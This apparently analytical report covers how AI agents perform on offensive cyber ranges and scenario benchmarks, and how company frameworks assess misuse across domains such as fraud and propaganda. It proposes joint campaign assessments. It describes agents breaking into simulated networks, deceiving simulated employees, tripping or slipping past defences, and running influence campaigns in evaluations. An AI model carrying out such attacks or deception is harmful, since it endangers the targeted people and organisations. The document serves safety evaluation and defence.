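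The AI Security Institute found that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version, and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The improvement on The Last Ones would be easy to miss in a test of single steps. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, the success rate at each step would only have to rise by about two percentage points, from 96.3% to 98.4%, to double the number of completed attacks.

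### A network without a planted route

The Last Ones guaranteed agents a route through the network because its builders had planted one. The AI Security Institute then spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company with stronger security and no planted route. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), the security firm SpecterOps helped build it and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run.

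The table gives the completed attacks on all three ranges. A dash means that the Institute's accounts give no result.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | None | – |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | None | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | None |
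| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | – | 12 of 12 |

The best score rose from zero to 100% between the releases of GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The range was meant to stay difficult for much longer. Both GPT-6 models now solve it every time, but the newer one is faster and cheaper. Constantin gives a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per solution for GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. An attacker with $10,000 could therefore pay for about 23 such attacks with the older model and 60 with the newer one, a difference that pass rates don't show.

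Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%. All twelve runs also attacked the same network, so they show how reliable the model is on that network but are much weaker evidence of how it would perform on one built differently.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also explains that a configuration error gave the agents more access to internal systems than the Institute intended, although they had no login details. The Institute treats the runs as attacks by someone who already has a foothold, so the runs are weak evidence about breaking in from outside. The next version of the range will test the two starting points separately. The Institute had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what an ordinary user of GPT-6.2 Astra could do.

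Other features of the range may have made the task harder than a real attack. The agents had no internet access, and the network contained no cloud systems or real users, which removed possible ways in. For these reasons, among others, the Institute calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". In another of the Institute's experiments, outside the ranges, a model found five separate steps that together let an ordinary user of a misconfigured cloud system reach other people's data. The search cost less than £150 in tokens, and the Institute's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the problem.

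### Tasks, paths and campaigns

Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, distinguishes three levels of test. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes them using an *attack tree*, a diagram of the different ways to reach a goal and the conditions that each step requires:

- A task-level test covers one skill, such as writing a piece of code.
- A path-level test covers a sequence of steps along one branch of the tree.
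- A campaign-level test simulates a full attack, with several possible routes, obstacles and incomplete information.

In the invented fraud, a task would be writing one false news article. A path would be following a set plan from the article through the conversation to a bank transfer. A campaign-level test would also require the agent to notice that the banks were blocking its transfers and look for another way to get paid. By these definitions, The Last Ones is close to a path-level test because it has a planted route, while Zero Energy is closer to campaign level.

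CyScenarioBench consists of private scenarios that Irregular builds by studying real incidents and placing similar decisions in new settings. Agents have to plan, choose between routes and recover from their own mistakes. According to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, models usually failed at these skills in late 2025. They could write correct commands and read logs, but over long attacks they lost track of the network, drifted from the goal or failed to abandon a dead end.

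Later results in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* show how much this has changed:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Single tasks: simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Single tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Single tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

GPT-5.6 Sol already scored so high on two of the three sets of single tasks that GPT-6 Astra could improve only a little. On the multi-stage scenarios, Astra's success rate was more than double Sol's. Small gains in reliability could explain this, as they could on The Last Ones, but so could better planning and recovery, which the single tasks barely test. Better evasion probably doesn't explain it, because the evasion score hardly changed.

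GPT-6 Astra also succeeded at least once on 9 of the 10 scenarios, which is more worrying than its 59% average success rate if an attacker can keep trying. The average is the better measure if the assessor expects defenders to stop the attacker after one failure.

The scenarios are private, so models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training, but outsiders cannot easily check the scenarios. They are also long. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* estimates that an offensive operation can take an expert weeks or months of guided effort, and argues that scenarios differ so much from single tasks that they need their own difficulty scale.

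Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. In a separate set of 226 challenges involving real software and devices, the model solved 86, but none in the hardest category. Yet it beat Zero Energy, which the Institute describes as a more secure network, every time. These results are compatible because an attacker needs only one workable route through a network's many machines, whereas a single well-protected product may offer no route at all. The accidental head start on Zero Energy probably explains some of the difference too.

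### Agents on RAND's challenges

Sperisen and colleagues gave the challenges from RAND's human trial to AI agents, which solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The instructions given to the agents contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and people stepped in only when programs stalled.

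In the human trial, a participant with a chatbot had to describe the problem, understand the advice, type the commands and report the results. An agent runs the commands and reads the output itself. If the participant's skill was the main limit on performance, a trial of chatbots measures how well a novice can follow instructions as much as how well the model can hack.

However, the agents in RAND's retest used models from 2026, while the trial's participants had used models from 2025. The retest therefore cannot show how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from letting the models act directly. Running the 2025 models as agents, or giving novices the 2026 models as chatbots, would help to separate the two effects.

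Whatever the cause, it would be a mistake when assessing today's risk to apply the trial's finding of little significant uplift to people who can hand the whole job to an agent, because the trial's participants used chatbots from 2025. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code now has access to attacks that were previously out of reach for novices. This is a reasonable inference, but they did not test it on novices. The researchers knew what the targets were and could recognise when a program had stalled. A beginner might do worse, but probably would not need the eight hours that the trial's participants had.

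One agent took advantage of progress that a different model had left on a target system. RAND sees this as a warning that AI could quickly exploit systems whose owners have only partly repaired the damage from an earlier attack. It also means that at least one agent did not start from a clean system, so its time and cost figures may make the challenge look easier than it was.

The retest doesn't undermine trials of laboratory work, because an agent that only uses software cannot take over that work. An agent can do much more of the work in hacking and text-message scams, so trials in those areas should include a group that can delegate the whole task, along with one that can only ask for advice.

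### Networks that do not fight back

RAND's challenges used passive systems with known weaknesses. The Institute's first two ranges had no active defenders either, and agents faced no penalty for actions that would have raised an alarm. Zero Energy had automatic security controls, but no security team watched the network or responded, so even that test gives no evidence on whether a model could stay hidden.

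Detection could greatly change the results. Suppose each action in a 32-step attack has a 2% chance of alerting a team that then shuts the attack down. An agent that gets every step right the first time will finish 52% of its attacks. If it needs three tries per step, it takes 96 actions and finishes only 14%. More tokens help on a passive network partly because they let the agent keep trying. They could help much less on a monitored network, where each extra try gives the defenders another chance to notice.

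*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI systems on eight company-like networks with 156 machines. Some of the networks contained decoys or defensive software. The best system, GPT-5.5 working through OpenAI's Codex agent, completed 31.7% of the tasks that begin after an attacker has entered a network. The agents sometimes got past the defences, but they also triggered decoys and left warning signs. These results are from June, before the release of GPT-6 Astra.

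A separate set of tests covered the entry stage, using 110 security flaws in 15 web applications. The same system found and exploited 16.1% of the flaws, or about 18, which averages more than one per application. An intruder needs only one flaw to get in, so the system could enter most of the applications if its successes were spread evenly, but only two or three if they were concentrated there. To estimate the chance of completing the entry stage, an assessor needs the share of applications with at least one success.

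Liu and colleagues also gave the systems hints of increasing detail, such as which pages of a web application contained a flaw. With more concrete hints, the best success rates rose from 16.1% to 33.0% for entry and from 31.7% to 46.3% for the later tasks. The same technique could help locate bottlenecks in any multi-stage test. If giving an agent the result of one stage greatly improves its chance of finishing, that stage was a bottleneck.

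Several results suggest that avoiding detection is the likely bottleneck on a defended network. Irregular found almost no improvement in evasion between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and the agents in the June tests kept giving themselves away. But Irregular's CyScenarioBench includes monitoring tools that respond to attackers, and GPT-6 Astra still averaged 59% on it. Defensive software does not always stop such agents, and it is much less clear how they would fare against skilled human defenders. Sperisen and colleagues recommend tests with active defenders, but warn that these are more expensive and that the results will depend on the defenders' skill. Such tests should also let the defenders use AI, because a test in which only the attacker has it exaggerates the attacker's advantage.

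### Tests that cross domains

CyScenarioBench comes closest to a test that crosses domains, because it combines hacking with manipulating people, which the Institute's ranges and its fraud study test separately. Some of Irregular's networks include simulated employees, who vary in how careful they are about security. An agent can try to deceive them, which requires keeping a story consistent over several exchanges and adapting when someone becomes suspicious. In some scenarios the agent also has to pick out login details from recordings of simulated meetings. The scores depend on how closely the simulated employees behave like real ones.

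In these scenarios the deception helps with the break-in. In real campaigns a break-in can also help with the deception, as when the Russian espionage group used data stolen from hotel wifi companies to choose its next victims. The scenarios also leave out propaganda, although it already appeared in DeepMind's data. Rodriguez and colleagues list brainstorming ideas for a public relations campaign among the recorded uses of AI, and they classify it under weaponization, along with writing malicious code.

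A cyber range could test the link from theft to fraud if the agent had to use what it stole. Suppose an agent breaks into a simulated company in 59% of attempts. It then tries to persuade simulated customers to send money, and succeeds with 25% of them if it has the company's records and 10% if it does not. Across all attempts, 18.9% of the customers pay. A cyber test would measure only the 59%, and a fraud test without stolen records would measure only the 10%. Neither test would show that attempting the break-in first nearly doubled the fraud's success rate. To measure that effect, researchers would have to run the fraud stage both with and without the stolen records.

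## Company risk thresholds and the gaps between domains

The policies that AI developers use to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards mostly set capability thresholds for one domain at a time, and they leave some domains out. So a test that links a break-in to a fraud would have no obvious place in them.

### What the frameworks cover

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known weapons, and the higher one if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. The other two concern AI systems that could carry out sabotage and AI that automates research. The policy has no threshold for hacking, fraud, propaganda or surveillance. It covers only the most extreme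 harms and leaves other concerns to Anthropic's rules for users and research on AI's effects on society.

Anthropic puts hacking and "harmful manipulation" in a separate compliance framework, which it uses to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two tiers for each. In the lower cyber tier, a model helps with known attack methods but still needs people to complete a large operation. In the upper tier, it runs whole operations alone and develops new methods. For manipulation, a model reaches the lower tier if it can automate more than half of the steps in setting up an influence campaign. It reaches the upper tier if it can run an entire campaign with less than 10% human oversight and can also win people's trust and change their beliefs over time. The manipulation tiers cover whole campaigns, but only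 within one domain.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks a capability only if its danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. Ordinary fraud would probably fail the novelty test, however much money victims lose in total.

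OpenAI's first framework tracked persuasion as a category. In 2025 OpenAI removed it and now relies on its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the change. Investigations can stop an operation like the "Date Bait" scam, but they begin after the model is in use. A threshold can change how a company releases the model.

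The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers weapons of mass destruction, hacking, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misaligned AI. Its manipulation threshold concerns models that could cause severe harm by changing people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. A very large fraud or propaganda campaign might qualify, but the framework has no separate threshold for either.

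The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most advanced models, it names four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Companies that follow it must also look for other risks of similar scale, including risks to fundamental rights, so mass surveillance could also qualify.

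| Framework | Fraud | Propaganda | Surveillance | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Rules for users | Manipulation tiers | Rules for users, tests of refusals | Overall risk assessment, no set method |
| OpenAI | Rules for users, investigations | Model rules, political limits, investigations | Rules for users, investigations | Thresholds apply to each category |
| Google DeepMind | Only as large-scale manipulation | Manipulation threshold | No threshold of its own | Thresholds apply to each domain |
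| EU Code | Not named | Harmful manipulation | Possible risk to fundamental rights | Each risk and the overall risk must be acceptable |

Anthropic's policy and the EU Code come closest to requiring a joint assessment, because both call for a judgement of overall risk. But neither gives a method for combining findings from different domains. A company could list its verdict for each domain, take the worst as the overall result, and never assess whether hacking and manipulation together make a fraud more likely to succeed.

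### How test results led to a release decision

The September system card shows how the method works in practice. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic tested it in each domain and reached a separate verdict:

| Domain | Some of the evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable | Treated as reached |
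| New chemical and biological weapons | Biology experts gave its help a median of 2 out of 4 | Not reached |
| Hacking | Working attacks in 245 of 250 trials on flaws in an old version of Firefox, with some protections removed | Lower tier |
| Harmful manipulation | Median scores of 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 in two simulated influence campaigns | Upper tier inconclusive |
| Automated AI research | Not close to replacing Anthropic's senior researchers | Not reached |

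Anthropic then released Fable 5.1 to the public with extra safeguards in high-risk areas, including biology and cybersecurity, and offered Mythos 5.1 to approved people and organisations. When the safeguards flag a request to Fable, the older Claude Opus 4.8 usually answers it instead. Anthropic concludes that Fable gives no more cyber uplift than Opus 4.8 already does. In November, Anthropic used the same arrangement for the next version, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

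Although the model stayed in the lower cyber tier, it performed so well that Anthropic added cyber safeguards. In April, Anthropic had gone further and kept Claude Mythos Preview from the general public because of its large increase in capabilities. A company can therefore act on evidence that its thresholds don't capture, including evidence about combinations, if someone collects it.

Manipulation was the hardest domain to judge. In the test, the model ran a campaign lasting several weeks on simulated social media, where platforms banned accounts and limited posting. It scored within the range for the upper tier. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the model had nearly reached the test's maximum score and because Claude played the people the model was trying to influence. One scenario aimed to discourage voters and the other to inflame social divisions. Neither required stealing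 documents or money, so the model could not use its hacking ability to make its propaganda more effective.

For surveillance, Anthropic measured how often the model refused harmful computer tasks. The model refused about 86% of 112 tasks, which covered surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse. This rate does not measure how much a surveillance operation would gain from the requests that get through.

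### A fraud that no single domain flags

Suppose that a company strengthens its safeguards whenever a model provides at least a fivefold uplift in any domain. A new model raises the chance of success at each of the five stages of the invented investment fraud from 50% to 70%. An influence team assesses the false news, and a fraud team assesses the other four stages:

| What the assessors examine | Without AI | With AI | Uplift |
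|---|---|---|---|
| False news only | 50% | 70% | 1.4 |
| The other four stages | 6.3% | 24% | 3.8 |
| The whole fraud | 3.1% | 16.8% | 5.4 |

Both teams correctly report an uplift below five, so the company changes nothing, even though the fraud as a whole has passed the limit. Lowering the limit to 3.5 would catch this case, but it would also restrict models that never give a campaign a fivefold uplift.

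The gap is wider than this because none of the frameworks above has a threshold for ordinary fraud. Only the influence team would be certain to report anything, and it might measure the wrong thing. Influence assessors look for effects on large populations, but the fraudsters' articles only have to convince a few hundred people already on their list. The articles could score very low for reach and still double the number of victims who pay.

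### A high score that changes little

A strong result in one domain can also exaggerate the danger. Suppose the model writes perfect false news, raising that stage's chance of success from 50% to 100%, but helps with no other stage, and strict banks hold the payment stage's chance at 2%. The influence team records the highest possible score, but the chance that the whole fraud succeeds rises only from 0.125% to 0.25%, which is one extra success in 800 attempts.

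Phishing may be a real example. Lukošiūtė and Swanda note that the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in phishing reports in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, which counts attacks, recorded a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a free domain registration service. If that explanation is right, phishing depended more on cheap domains than on well-written emails.

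Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that criminals may have been slow to adopt AI. The counts would also miss any increase in the number of people fooled by each email attack. By 2026 AI was running whole conversations with victims, as in the dating-app operation, so figures from 2023 are weak evidence about fraud today.

### Why safeguards see only part of a campaign

Many safeguards judge a single request, conversation or account, but a campaign can span many of each. As in biology, a single request often looks innocent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 64% of requests when Lukošiūtė and Swanda stated an attacker's purpose openly, and with 93% when they described the same tasks neutrally. They argue that refusing would often be wrong, because a system administrator might have the same question.

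Looking at whole conversations helps in assessing misuse. Anthropic's cyber safeguards screen all traffic for anything related to hacking, then a second model helps decide whether to block the conversation. Anthropic trained this second model mainly on long tasks by AI agents because such tasks make large-scale abuse possible. Tests of single requests can also make a model look safer than it is. On harmful requests about elections, Mythos 5.1 responded acceptably 99.67% of the time to single requests but only 90% of the time in longer conversations. The two tests used different cases, so the gap does not measure the effect of length alone.

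Even a whole conversation may reveal little about the investment fraud. Requests to write news articles resemble publishing work, requests to invent an adviser's career resemble fiction writing, and requests to answer investors' questions resemble customer service. Suppose one customer in 10,000 is a fraudster, each of five kinds of request is three times as common among fraudsters as among honest customers, and the requests are independent pieces of evidence. The odds that a customer who makes all five is a fraudster are then about 1 to 41.

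As with the biology researchers, such a pattern would justify a closer look but not an automatic ban. To find it, a company may have to connect accounts and examine more of its honest customers' activity, which would reduce those customers' privacy. The company still wouldn't see any stage that used another company's model.

### The debate over separate assessments

Assessing each domain separately is easiest to justify when a catastrophe depends on a few bottlenecks. Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons concerns one of these, the scarcity of expert knowledge. If a group cannot recruit experts and a model cannot replace them, better propaganda will not give the group a new weapon. Assessors can then concentrate on the missing expertise and ignore most combinations of AI help across domains.

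A threshold built around one scarce skill works only if assessors have found the right bottleneck. For the procurement manager in Moscow, the bottleneck may have been finding a willing supplier. Such a threshold would not suit fraud, because the damage adds up from many small successes and the hardest stage varies from group to group.

Specialisation is another practical reason to assess domains separately. A virologist has no reason to know how banks detect false payments, and a fraud investigator cannot judge a laboratory plan. But they can contribute to a joint assessment without doing each other's jobs if each specifies what their stage receives from the one before and passes to the next, and someone checks that these descriptions match.

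Some evidence suggests that AI can help people combine expertise quickly. In an exercise in the September system card, five biologists worked in teams with specialists in using AI models to plan a defence against an invented crop disease. Graders could not reliably distinguish the plans of the two teams that included plant disease specialists from those of the three with general microbiologists. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. However, five teams is a very small sample, and the exercise combined knowledge of biology and AI, not of two kinds of crime.

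There are also too many combinations to test for every new model. Anthropic sorts misuse into seven areas, which can combine in 120 ways even if their order doesn't matter. But some combinations are more common than others in real operations. In the twelve cases compared earlier, profiling often went together with propaganda or deception, so a company could learn a lot from testing four or five combinations.

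Choosing only a few campaigns to assess means predicting which ones matter. Lukošiūtė and Swanda discuss the objection that nobody can do this reliably, so researchers should test abilities broadly and treat the results as an early warning. They agree that their list of risk factors is incomplete, but reply that researchers have limited time and must set priorities anyway. The two approaches work well together because quick tests of single abilities can cover every new model, while joint assessments cover the few campaigns that seem most likely or most harmful.

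Finally, a clear threshold can make a company act. One night in August 2026, OpenAI's staff concluded that they could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the framework's highest level, in a forthcoming model called Astra. The company announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). An estimate built from several domains, with wide uncertainty, might have led to weeks of argument instead.

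However, it can be unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident whether Mythos 5.1 passes even the lower weapons threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the next version had not reached the higher one, but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what result would have counted as reaching it. It can also be unclear what a company will do once a model crosses a threshold. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI had not yet specified what it would do about Critical capabilities when it revised its framework in 2025.

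Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue more broadly that capability scores miss real-world risk, which supports joint assessment. They put 100 realistic questions about hacking to three leading models of the time. The models complied with at least 90% of the questions, and their accuracy ranged from 33% to 55%. Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk to be moderate, because the help saved attackers some time but did not greatly cut their costs, let them reach many more victims or enable a novice to complete an attack. Someone who saw only the scores might have concluded that the models were very dangerous.

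Those conclusions are out of date because agents in 2026 can carry out attacks, not just answer questions. The reasoning still holds, and it can raise a risk estimate as well as lower one, since a modest score at the stage that takes the most labour may matter more than an excellent score at any other stage.

A joint assessment should therefore add to domain thresholds, not replace them. The thresholds let a company act quickly on a severe danger in one domain, while the joint assessment is meant to find campaigns that don't reach the threshold in any single domain. It can have its own trigger, such as a fivefold uplift in any of the chosen campaigns.

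### A joint assessment in five steps

The assessors begin by choosing a few scenarios. Three could come from observed cases: false news used to find victims for a fraud, a break-in to get data for exposing people, and profiling that leads to personal deception. A fourth could be a campaign not found in those cases, such as propaganda based on stolen documents, so that the company prepares for more than it has already seen.

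Lukošiūtė and Swanda's risk factors could be used to rank the candidates. Criminals are more likely to adopt AI if it cuts their costs, lets them handle more targets, takes little skill to use and does not make them easier to detect. The harm is likely to be greater if the tool attracts capable actors, makes new kinds of attack possible or brings in many new attackers. They recommend considering these factors before building any tests, which could save months of work on an ability that nobody would use.

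Next, the assessors map the stages, recording what each needs from earlier ones and what counts as success. For each stage, they also need separate baselines for how the group would manage with no AI and with other available models. They include costs in the map because these affect which victims are worth pursuing. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite a 2024 METR analysis that found AI cost about a thirtieth as much as human labour on tasks both could do.

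The third step is to test the likely bottlenecks. In the fraud with strict banks, the assessors would start with the payment stage. They would test the model with its safeguards to see what help an ordinary user can get, then without them to see how much more help would be available if the safeguards failed.

Then they run the whole chain where this is safe. They can stage a break-in on a cyber range, and volunteers who have agreed to some deception can play the victims. For weapons, the run has to stop at a plan, which experts then judge. Anthropic already does this within biology and chemistry, asking experts to rate whole scenarios for feasibility and for the model's uplift. These ratings can differ widely. Two chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it zero.

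Finally, the assessors combine the results and state the uncertainty. Suppose they estimate that, with AI, each of the fraud's first four stages has a 55% to 65% chance of success, and payment has a 2% to 10% chance. Multiplying the low figures gives a 0.18% chance that the whole fraud succeeds, and the high figures give 1.8%. Uncertainty about payment accounts for a factor of five in this nearly tenfold range, and uncertainty about the other four stages together accounts for a factor of about two. Another month of testing should therefore go to payment. The full range is probably too wide, because the five estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. Random sampling from the five ranges would give a better overall range.

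Companies have some practice at combining separate risk assessments. In its case on misaligned AI, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out eight claims, assesses separate pathways to harm and then gives an overall judgement. A report on compound misuse could have the same structure.

### Cost and ways to go wrong

A large AI company could afford a modest version. SaferAI's expert study cost $10,000 for one scenario, so four would cost about $40,000. Running agents 30 times on each scenario would add about $20,000, assuming each run costs the $168 that GPT-6.2 Astra needed to solve Zero Energy. A bottleneck trial large enough to detect a rise from 2% to 4% needs about 2,280 people. At an assumed $50 per person, four trials, one for each scenario, would cost about $460,000. The total is roughly half a million dollars, compared with the $46 million estimated earlier for a full trial with human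 teams. This excludes staff and the simulated environments, which could easily cost more than everything else.

Time is a tighter limit. The expert study took eight weeks and Zero Energy took five months to build, while Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 only ten weeks apart. A company could not repeat the whole exercise for every model. Anthropic's policy already requires a risk report with an overall assessment every three to six months. Anthropic could include the full exercise in that report and use each system card to report whether the new model did much better at the known bottlenecks.

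Scenarios based on observed cases could still mislead, because they will underrepresent skilled groups that escape detection. A low chance of success for the whole campaign can also hide gains from AI at individual stages, which would matter if the stage holding the campaign back became easier. Assessors should therefore publish the result for each stage along with the total.

Companies could also choose convenient answers. An assessor who compares a model only with its competitors, or picks scenarios after seeing the test results, can make almost any uplift look small. Setting the scenarios, baselines and trigger in advance would make this harder, and so would outside review. Anthropic's policy requires outside review only when a risk report covers a model that has reached the threshold for automated AI research and the report's public version omits significant information. The company's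 oversight trust can also request a review.

Reviewers would need details that should not be public, because a full account of a campaign's weakest stage could show criminals where to spend their money. A company could account for groups that use several models by including freely downloadable models at some stages of the chain in its assessment, which requires no cooperation from competitors.
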